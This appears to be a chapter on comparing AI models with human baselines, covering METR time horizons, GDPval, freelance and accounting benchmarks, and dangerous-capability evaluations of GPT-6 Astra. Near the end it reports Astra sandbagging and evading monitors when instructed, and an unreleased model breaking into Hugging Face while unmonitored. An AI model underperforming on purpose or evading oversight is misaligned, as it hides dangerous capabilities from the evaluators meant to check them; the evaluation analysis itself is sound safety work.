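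If METR had hired engineers who were twice as fast, every task would be half as long, and a model with a 4-hour horizon would have a 2-hour horizon despite solving the same tasks. Because people's failed attempts are left out, a 4-hour horizon also doesn't show whether people would succeed on more or less than 50% of 4-hour tasks. The horizon is not a claim that the model matches human performance, though readers often take it for one. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that posts sharing the chart tend to imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

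### How precise the horizons are

METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the METR researchers who developed the measure wrote, in notes on its limits, that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for many of those were guesses.

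The result for Opus 4.6 also depended heavily on how METR analysed the data. METR published these alternatives in March 2026:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR had kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, the model's horizon falls even though it gets credit for extra successes. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks force the standard curve to slope gently, so it reaches 50% later. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply and reach 50% sooner. The last row depends on only a handful of tasks, because Opus 4.6 did particularly well on a few public ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

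Measurements of how long people take to complete tasks are another source of error. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically collected about four human attempts per task and used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks. It also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

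*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, put the failed human attempts back into the data, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for errors in the task lengths was about as large but lowered them. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a model measured at 4 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2 hours.

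The rate of progress is more certain than the horizons themselves. If everyone METR timed was too slow by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, but the time they take to double is unchanged. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. It changed more when METR (2026) expanded its task suite in January, falling from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023.

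METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete almost all of the tasks. In May, METR warned that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite's replacement came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results for AI research and development in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

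The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. METR compared such estimates with measured times in the old suite and concluded that 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. If the new estimates are no better, a task listed at 40 hours might take 10 hours, or 160. Errors on single tasks partly cancel out across a suite, but a shared tendency to overestimate long tasks would not.

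### Where a model becomes more reliable than people

An alternative measure also counts people's failed attempts. One curve is fitted to the model's success rate and another to the success rate of the people METR tested, and the measure is the task length at which the two curves cross. The model is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones.

The calculation is easier with log odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. These fall in a straight line, *a* − *b* log₂ *t*, as tasks get longer. With *m* for the model and *h* for the humans, the lines cross at

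$$t^* = 2^{(a_m - a_h)/(b_m - b_h)}$$

The people METR tested had a 50% success rate on tasks of 98 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had the same rate on tasks of 137 minutes. But GPT-5's success rate fell faster as tasks got longer, and people were more reliable on tasks longer than 269 minutes (about four and a half hours).

For Claude Opus 4.5, the same formula gave 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The model's line and the people's were almost parallel (*b* was 0.40 and 0.38), so the formula divided by a number close to zero. The figure is absurd, but it does indicate that the model was at least as reliable as these people on tasks of every length in the suite.

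But the people may not have tried very hard. By the curve fitted to their results, they would complete only 22% of 16-hour tasks, and METR has questioned whether it gave them enough incentive. If better-motivated people completed 50% of those tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would drop to 35.9 minutes, and the model would be behind people on anything longer instead of ahead of them at every practical length.

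The 50% is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. METR also reports that some people failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so their 22% probably underestimates what professionals can do. Microsoft and IBM had a similar dispute, but the effect here is much larger. METR's human results are a reasonable measure of a task's length, which depends on the people who finished it, but a poor standard for reliability, which depends just as much on the people who gave up.

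### Tasks cleaner than real work

The most common criticism of the time horizon is that its tasks are unrealistic. METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and a program that can check the answer. Much real work has neither and draws on earlier conversations and knowledge of a company's systems.

METR agrees with much of this. It made the tasks self-contained to be fair to both sides, and it suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in 2 hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

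METR's researchers also point out that automatically marked tests resemble model training, because developers have models practise on tasks that a program can mark. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR or any other test writer would have to invent more realistic practice tasks than the developers do.

The November update therefore includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's staff to use. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind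 to estimate a doubling time for judgment.

Company records show how large the difference might be. The same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to compare 80% horizons on internal work with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

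These ratios compare real work with an extrapolation, not with a measurement on METR's suite. The 80% standard also makes them very sensitive to impossible requests, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than one request in five is impossible as worded, no model or employee can reach 80% at any task length. To find out how far the models are behind people, the companies would have to give people a sample of the same requests. Still, impossible requests alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the gap is consistent with what METR found on messy tasks.

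### Finished work, judged by professionals

Other researchers compare a model's finished work with a professional's instead of relying on timing. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. Other professionals in the same field then compared the human and model versions without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

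In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. A model at parity with people wins as often as it loses, so its wins and ties together exceed 50% if there are any ties. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore below parity. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so it was ahead of people unless more than two fifths of the comparisons were ties.

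Two human graders agreed about 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with people about 66% of the time. Suppose that one version is always truly better and that each grader spots it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two graders then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1 - q)^2$$

which is 71% if *q* is about 0.82. A model whose work was better on only 20% of tasks would win 31% of the comparisons (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18), and one that was better on 80% would win only 69%. Disagreement among graders therefore pulls every result towards 50%. It cannot put a weaker model in the lead in the long run, but it makes the model look closer to people than it is. Some of the disagreement is presumably legitimate, since two lawyers can prefer different briefs.

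GDPval has a stronger human baseline than most tests because its human participants were experienced and worked in their own field. Its coverage is weaker, since the tasks are fully described, the necessary files are attached, and nobody has to work out what the client wants or revise a draft after a complaint.

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who built it, gave AI agents the client's brief and files, and evaluators compared the result with the freelancer's. A project counts as a success if a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. A video with a missing scene or a drawing that doesn't match the floor plan normally fails, even if the rest is good.

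In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026. With 240 projects in the index, chance could move the 41.3% by about six points either way, which is too little to explain the rise or Fable's lead.

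Parity with a typical freelancer is well below a perfect score, so Fable's 41.3% does not mean that it has covered 41% of the distance to human level. The index includes only projects where the client accepted the freelancer's work, just as METR's task lengths exclude failed attempts. A second freelancer who took on the same projects would miss some deadlines, misread some briefs and produce some work that evaluators liked less. If the two freelancers were equally good and never tied, the second would succeed on 50% of the projects. Only a test of a second group of freelancers could show what score amounts to parity.

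### Twelve accountants

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compares models with people on identical tasks, scored the same way. The study comes from Mercor, which recruits experts and sells data to AI developers. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, whom it calls junior, with an average of five and a half years' experience. They worked on four exercises in closing a company's books at the end of a month, which meant searching its files for the right numbers, doing the sums and delivering a table.

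The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. Mercor calculated that each correctly met requirement cost $0.21 with the model and $10.35 with an accountant. It had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement.

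The result easily meets the third premise of a parity claim. The gap is 63 points, and even the best accountant did worse than the model, so no sensible equivalence margin would change the conclusion. The second premise is also plausible because these exercises have right answers, although Mercor both wrote and scored them.

The human baseline is fair only for claims about licensed accountants who work alone in an unfamiliar company, with no colleague to ask. The scoring was also harsh, because Mercor had originally written the tasks to defeat AI models and had added hidden requirements that built on each other. For example, if one overlooked invoice affects eight of ten graded figures, an accountant who does everything else correctly scores 20%. The task writers had expected juniors to score about 30%, so the 37% does not suggest that these accountants were unusually weak.

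The study falls short on coverage because twenty attempts at four exercises still cover only four exercises, all of them about following detailed instructions through a set of files. Barton acknowledges that models do this kind of work best and that the study left out client communication and asking the right questions. Nobody tested the fifth premise, whether the result holds in a real accounts department. The title nevertheless says that AI "Now Outperforms Junior Accountants". The evidence supports the narrower claim that leading models beat these accountants at well-defined month-end exercises.

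### Why the same models get such different verdicts

| Test | What people provide | What the model must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | The time a task takes | Pass, usually by an automatic check, half the time | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week |
| GDPval | A rival piece of work | Win or tie in a blind comparison | GPT-5.2: 70.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | Work that a client accepted | Produce something at least as good | GPT-6 Astra: about 21% |
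| Mercor's accountants | A score on the same exercises | Meet a list of requirements | Claude Opus 5: 100%, people 37% |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. Current models are better at working with files of numbers and computer code than at work that depends on how something looks or moves, as many freelance projects do. GPT-6 Astra also scored almost 40 points below people on the visual questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense.

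The same work can get very different results depending on the rule for success. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently. On a test that awards marks for each requirement, the model scores 95% on average. A client who rejects the project if anything is missing would accept it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), or 21% if there were 30 requirements. Longer projects contain more chances to fail, so a strict client will usually judge the model more harshly than an examiner who gives partial credit.

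The tests also treat human failure differently. Mercor counted every mistake its accountants made, so a model could beat them without being perfect. The Remote Labor Index compares the model only with successful human work. If Mercor had kept only the accountants' best tables, the gap between them and the model would have been quite different. If the Remote Labor Index had included projects that clients rejected, GPT-6 Astra would have been compared with some weaker human work. A buyer should therefore rely on the test whose tasks and rule for success resemble the buyer's own work, not on the average of the four.

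### Declarations of general intelligence

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, answers yes. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in it that general intelligence requires competence across many fields but not perfection, and that critics who demand that a machine match the best human in every field are using a standard every human would fail.

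That is a fair objection to an excessive baseline, but the comment's claim is about a typical individual, so it does not follow that a model can replace the specialists people consult. The comment also relied partly on a version of Turing's test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Such tests measure how closely a model resembles a human, not the quality of its work. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a reply in *Nature* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, rejected the inference from test performance to intelligence.

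More test results would not settle that part of the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the results are evidence of. They could settle a narrower question, such as whether one model does at least as well as the median adult on a stated list of tasks. Anyone who declares that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived still has to choose the tasks and the adults, and existing definitions of AGI differ on both.

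OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft once tied some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI reaching AGI, which OpenAI's board could originally declare by itself. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. The public announcement did not name the experts or specify a test, a human baseline or a pass mark.

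An independent panel's judgment is better than a declaration by the company that stands to gain. But without agreed criteria, the panel would have had to choose a definition after seeing the models' results, with billions of dollars depending on the choice. The companies removed much of that pressure in April 2026 by revising the agreement so that the payments run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

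## Human comparisons in tests for dangerous capabilities

A developer gains customers by announcing that its model works as well as an accountant or a doctor. But it benefits from finding that the model can't help make a biological weapon or break into a bank's computers, because a model that can needs expensive safeguards and may be released later. Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could give serious help with harm. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. A finding that a model is below a threshold is called a rule-out.

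Many thresholds for dangerous capabilities compare the model with people, so showing that a model falls below one requires a fair human baseline, just as claiming parity does. But in these tests, the developer has a reason to hope that the people do well.

### People as a yardstick

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 covers many of the same topics.

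| Threshold | Human yardstick |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Helps "novices", people with a basic technical background, to create known threats |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Helps an expert to develop a new threat, or does all the work without people |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career research engineer as an assistant |
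| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Is a "superhuman" research scientist, or achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, both levels | No particular group of people |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replaces "world-leading specialists", of whom there may be only hundreds |
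| Anthropic, AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed |

Some of these thresholds are about people the model might help, and others are about people it might replace. A model could help an undergraduate a lot without being able to replace a single specialist, so one test score isn't enough to judge both.

Both companies also use baselines from the past. OpenAI's novice has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An outdated baseline is a defect in an ordinary parity claim, but here a fixed starting date shows the combined effect of successive models. If each of five models raises a novice's chance of completing some task by three percentage points over the previous model, no single increase looks alarming,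 but the total is 15 points.

The policies are less exact about evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. OpenAI's thresholds may also change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its newest systems. In September, OpenAI still used the thresholds in the table to judge GPT-6 Astra.

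### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement. It used quite different methods to reach these ratings.

For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared its scores with those of experts. Astra's safety training makes it refuse some of the questions, so the company also calculated scores that count every refusal as a correct answer.

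| Test | Experts' score used as the threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% (80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 experts) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

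Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, despite the one low score. It added that laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion.

For the Critical threshold in biology, the company had no human scores to report. It asked Astra to make predictions, such as how changes to a protein would affect its function, and compared most of them with unpublished laboratory results. On three of the four tests, it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts to choose the pass mark, and each time it described the choice as difficult. Astra fell short on all four. On the protein test, it scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and the pass mark was 0.60. That mark reflects what experts would find worrying, which may differ from what experts can do. If a specialist with the same data would score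 0.35, Astra is already better than the specialist on this test but still counts as "below Critical".

In cybersecurity, OpenAI needed no human baseline because it could watch the model carry out attacks in a controlled setting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra's training data had included these flaws, so it built a new test from 20 newer ones. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

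The same model compares much more favorably with people in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describing it as "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar environments. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. This is consistent with a rating below High in self-improvement, since the tasks and the people are different. But the parity claim requires evidence that the model has an ability, while the rating requires evidence that it lacks one.

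### The burden of proof reverses

To rule out a dangerous capability defined by human level, a developer has to show that its model is worse than people at the relevant tasks, whereas a claim that the model has reached human level requires showing that it is at least as good.

It is harder to show that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability than to show that it has one. OpenAI notes that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what Astra can do, because better prompting, more training or longer attempts might bring out more. A lower bound is enough to show that a system can do something. If Astra solved the levels of ARC-AGI-3, then it can solve them. Ruling out a capability requires an upper bound, and failed attempts don't provide one, however many there are, without an argument that the testers tried hard enough.

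Chance matters in both cases, and the same rule with three verdicts (at least as good, worse, not settled) applies. Suppose experts get 60% of the questions wrong on a test of dangerous knowledge and a model gets 64% wrong. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −6 to 14 points, and the agreed equivalence margin is five points.

| Statement | What the interval must show | What it shows |
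|---|---|---|
| "The model is as good as experts" | Upper end below 5 | Upper end is 14 |
| "The model is below expert level" | Lower end above 5 | Lower end is −6 |

The result is not settled, so the developer should make neither statement. Without the rule, a marketing department could call the four-point gap "near-expert performance" while the safety team called it "below expert level". The developer should treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold until a larger test settles the result.

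A wide margin makes it easier to claim that a model performs at human level, because it forgives a larger shortfall, and harder to rule out a dangerous capability, because the model has to be further behind. A developer free to choose would therefore want a wide margin in its advertising and none in its safety report, while the public should want the reverse. The margin for ruling out a capability should also allow for any further capability users might draw out of the model after release. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, similarly allowed lighter safeguards for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. To apply such a rule consistently, testers have to set the required distance before they see the score.

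Astra's one low score in laboratory biology shows how easily an attempt to rule out a dangerous capability can fail. On the published protocols, it scored 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, almost nine points below the experts' 54%. But the test has only 108 questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the interval just reaches the experts' score. This rough calculation treats the experts' figure as exact, although it comes from only 19 people. OpenAI was right, on these numbers, not to use the score to rule anything out.

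The company's handling of the cyber threshold is a better example. On 7 August, before OpenAI had finished testing Astra, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, restricted its network access and paused any work on it that did not meet the new rules. More than three weeks later, the company concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

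Responding cautiously to unsettled results has drawbacks. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required, and OpenAI expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. But too little caution also carries risk. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. According to Constantin, nobody was monitoring that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

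Requiring stricter safeguards after an unsettled result also gives a developer that believes its model is harmless a reason to pay for a larger and better test. If such a result counted as a pass instead, the cheapest way to pass would be to test as little as possible.

### Which way each error pushes

Errors in a comparison with people don't all make a safety decision worse. Some bring the safeguards in too early and others too late.

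| Flaw in the test | Model looks | Safeguards come |
|---|---|---|
| The people are hurried, unpaid or outside their field | Too strong | Early |
| The model has already seen the answers | Too strong | Early |
| The baseline is the best expert or a whole team | Too weak | Late |
| The model has poor prompts, few tools or little time | Too weak | Late |
| The testers count refusals as wrong answers | Too weak | Late |

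A weak human baseline or leaked answers make an AI system look more capable relative to humans than it is. This invalidates a claim of human-level performance but makes a safety decision more cautious. Errors that understate the system's ability only make a product claim too modest, but in a safety test they can lead evaluators to rule out a dangerous capability that the system has. A careful team that applies its product benchmark habits to safety tests may therefore guard against the wrong errors.

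In one respect, OpenAI's biology thresholds tend to flag models late. Where it could, OpenAI used the 80th percentile of experts, which on the virology test is a score of 31%, compared with an average of 22.1%. On the test of tacit knowledge, it used the experts' most common answer to each question, and a group's consensus is usually more accurate than its typical member. But the High threshold is about helping novices, who would benefit from an average virologist's advice. The choice made no difference to Astra's rating, but it could have delayed the rating of an earlier model.

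In one test of tacit knowledge, refusals nearly changed the verdict. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused, or only partly answered, another 16. Counting those 16 as wrong gives a score of 63.3%, well below the experts' 80%. Counting them as right gives 90%, and leaving them out gives 86% (38 of 44). The 63.3% reflects the model's refusals as well as its knowledge, but someone who found a way around the refusals would be limited only by its knowledge.

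Testers can avoid some of this by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse, but this version is not always the stronger one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, mentions an earlier OpenAI model that did better on two tests with its safeguards than without them. Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 on the protein test, against 0.40 for the ordinary version, and OpenAI reported the higher figure. Reporting the best of several results is good practice when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability, though it would be bad practice when claiming that a model performs well.

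Elicitation means using prompting, tools, time and training to bring out a model's best performance. A model might thwart it by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and evade its monitors, Astra could do so without detection. This finding rests largely on tests in which the company told the model to misbehave, so it is not evidence that Astra held back in the biology tests. But it does mean that seeing no sign of cheating is weaker evidence than it used to be that a low score is accurate. Under the Preparedness Framework, testers who cannot overcome sandbagging should assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. Sandbagging doesn't cast the same doubt on a claim of high capability, because a model can't raise its score by trying less.

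### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology test that OpenAI used has become a common reference point. It comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists who had a doctorate or were working towards one wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes something that has gone wrong in a laboratory, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. The test-taker has to pick every true statement and no false one, and gets no credit for a partly correct answer.

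The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1%. Models have scored far higher:

| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, average | 22.1% |
| Virologists, 78th percentile | 30.8% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 35% |
| OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), tested by OpenAI | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested by SecureBio | 57.8% |

The last two figures differ partly because SecureBio left out the questions that Astra refused, while OpenAI's figure counts them as wrong.

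The scoring accounts for much of why the experts averaged only 22.1%. Suppose every question had six statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 78% of the time, independently. The virologist would get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.225). A model with Astra's score would need to be right about 91% of the time on each statement. On these assumptions, a score two and a half times as high reflects an advantage of 13 points on individual statements. That is still a large advantage, since it more than halves the number of mistakes, but "two and a half times as good as a virologist" would be a poor description.

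The format can also hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version with a single correct choice per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on that version, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no more capable in virology. The 35% and 44% come from SecureBio's later tests in the harder format. (The o3 report also used an early variant with slightly different questions.) A test that has reached its ceiling understates risk, because it makes each new model look no more dangerous than the last.

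The Astra system card does not specify whether each virologist answered questions from their own specialty, how long they had or whether they could look things up. If, for example, specialists in plant viruses had to answer questions about human viruses, the average score would understate their expertise, and the threshold would trigger safeguards earlier than intended.

A more basic doubt is whether the score is relevant to weapons. The test supplies a list of statements that includes the right diagnosis, which a scientist in a laboratory wouldn't have. That objection has less force against OpenAI's whole set of tests, because Astra also beat the experts' threshold on short-answer questions about unpublished protocols. But none of these questions requires anyone to carry out a procedure. OpenAI uses them because it hypothesises that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles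 for a novice. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* concedes that the company's assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" and can't definitively predict misuse. The virology scores support the claim that Astra is better than most virologists at diagnosing written laboratory problems. Judging whether that would make a novice dangerous requires evidence about novices.

### Whether novices do better with a model

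The direct way to find out is an uplift study, in which researchers measure how much access to a model improves people's performance compared with ordinary tools such as a web search. They usually assign people at random to work with the model or without it. The uplift is then

$$U = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

where each *p* is the share of a group that completes the task.

What participants have to do in a trial matters a great deal, because a model could do well in a planning trial and still make no difference to laboratory work. McCaslin and colleagues mention a controlled trial in which Anthropic measured how far its Claude 4 models helped people with acquisition and planning for biological weapons. They consider such trials valuable but warn that outsiders need to be able to examine the methods. A study of planning ends with a written plan, which a model can largely write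 itself. A laboratory study also tests whether a novice can carry out the advice, so it comes closer to testing OpenAI's hypothesis about practical skill. OpenAI lists earlier laboratory studies among its evidence, and it has worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on the role of AI in laboratory work.

A test of how much an AI system helps novices can give a different result from a test of whether it matches experts. In an invented example, a beginner must get all three stages of a harmless laboratory procedure right, and the chances of success at each stage are independent.

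| Beginner works with | Choosing a method | Adapting the instructions | Carrying them out | Whole procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web search | 50% | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8.1% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 30% | 10.8% |

Model A might match experts on every written test while Model B fails them all. B might still give a beginner more help, perhaps because it asks for photographs and detects when the beginner is holding the pipette badly. A rule-out based on expert scores would restrict A but allow B to be released with light safeguards.

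Even a model that outscores every virologist may add little for beginners who fail because they don't know what to ask or because they give up after the first failed attempt. An expert with the same model might gain far more, which is why OpenAI's Critical threshold covers help for experts separately.

As with speech recognisers, a small uplift study can easily miss a real difference. If four of 20 novices succeed with a model and two of 20 succeed without it, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference runs from roughly −12 to 32 points. That result is compatible with a model that quadruples a novice's chances of success. To narrow the interval to ±5 points at these success rates, researchers would need about 380 people in each group, and few laboratories could train and supervise that many beginners. A small study that finds no significant uplift should be treated as inconclusive.

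Without a stated margin, even a very large study couldn't show whether Astra had crossed OpenAI's threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High threshold in biology does not make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 300 novices try a task with a model and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, which is a hundred times 0.01%. A study of practical size could therefore rule out that the model enables most novices, but not that it enables a rare one who is unusually talented or persistent, and who may be the one to worry about.

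OpenAI's threshold compares a novice who has a model with one who has the tools of 2021, but many search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. If the control group is allowed to use those answers, the study will measure only what the new model adds to older ones, and will understate the uplift as the threshold defines it.

### What developers report about their human baselines

Readers can judge these comparisons only if developers describe them. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to draw up their standard, called STREAM. Its 28 criteria cover written tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A developer that used a human baseline should report:

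- who the people were and how the developer recruited them
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's
- how the developer got them to do their best

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another point of comparison. Other criteria cover the exact version of the model tested, the safeguards that were switched on, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. The developer should also say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing sensitive details to an independent body that can vouch for them in the report.

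Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports predated STREAM and were among the most detailed available. Still, no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, even partly. The best-described tests met 11 of 20 in the o3 report and 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report.

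The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that scores had risen but not whether they had passed human scores. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. They note that one of the three leads needs correcting, because the experts took a harder format of the virology test than the model did. The comparison still changes how the report reads, because the model was not clearly below the experts on any of the six tests.

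No report fully described how testers elicited the model's capabilities, and none stated concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong. These omissions matter most when a report concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor elicitation unless they have the elicitation details. If the conditions aren't fixed in advance, a developer can also explain away a high score after seeing it.

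STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, as McCaslin and colleagues stress, so a developer could meet every criterion by thoroughly describing a bad test. OpenAI's 2026 system card describes its expert baselines in some detail, giving the number of people and the percentile for three of the four tests. Readers can see from these details that its thresholds tend to flag a capability late.

### Whether human level is the right threshold

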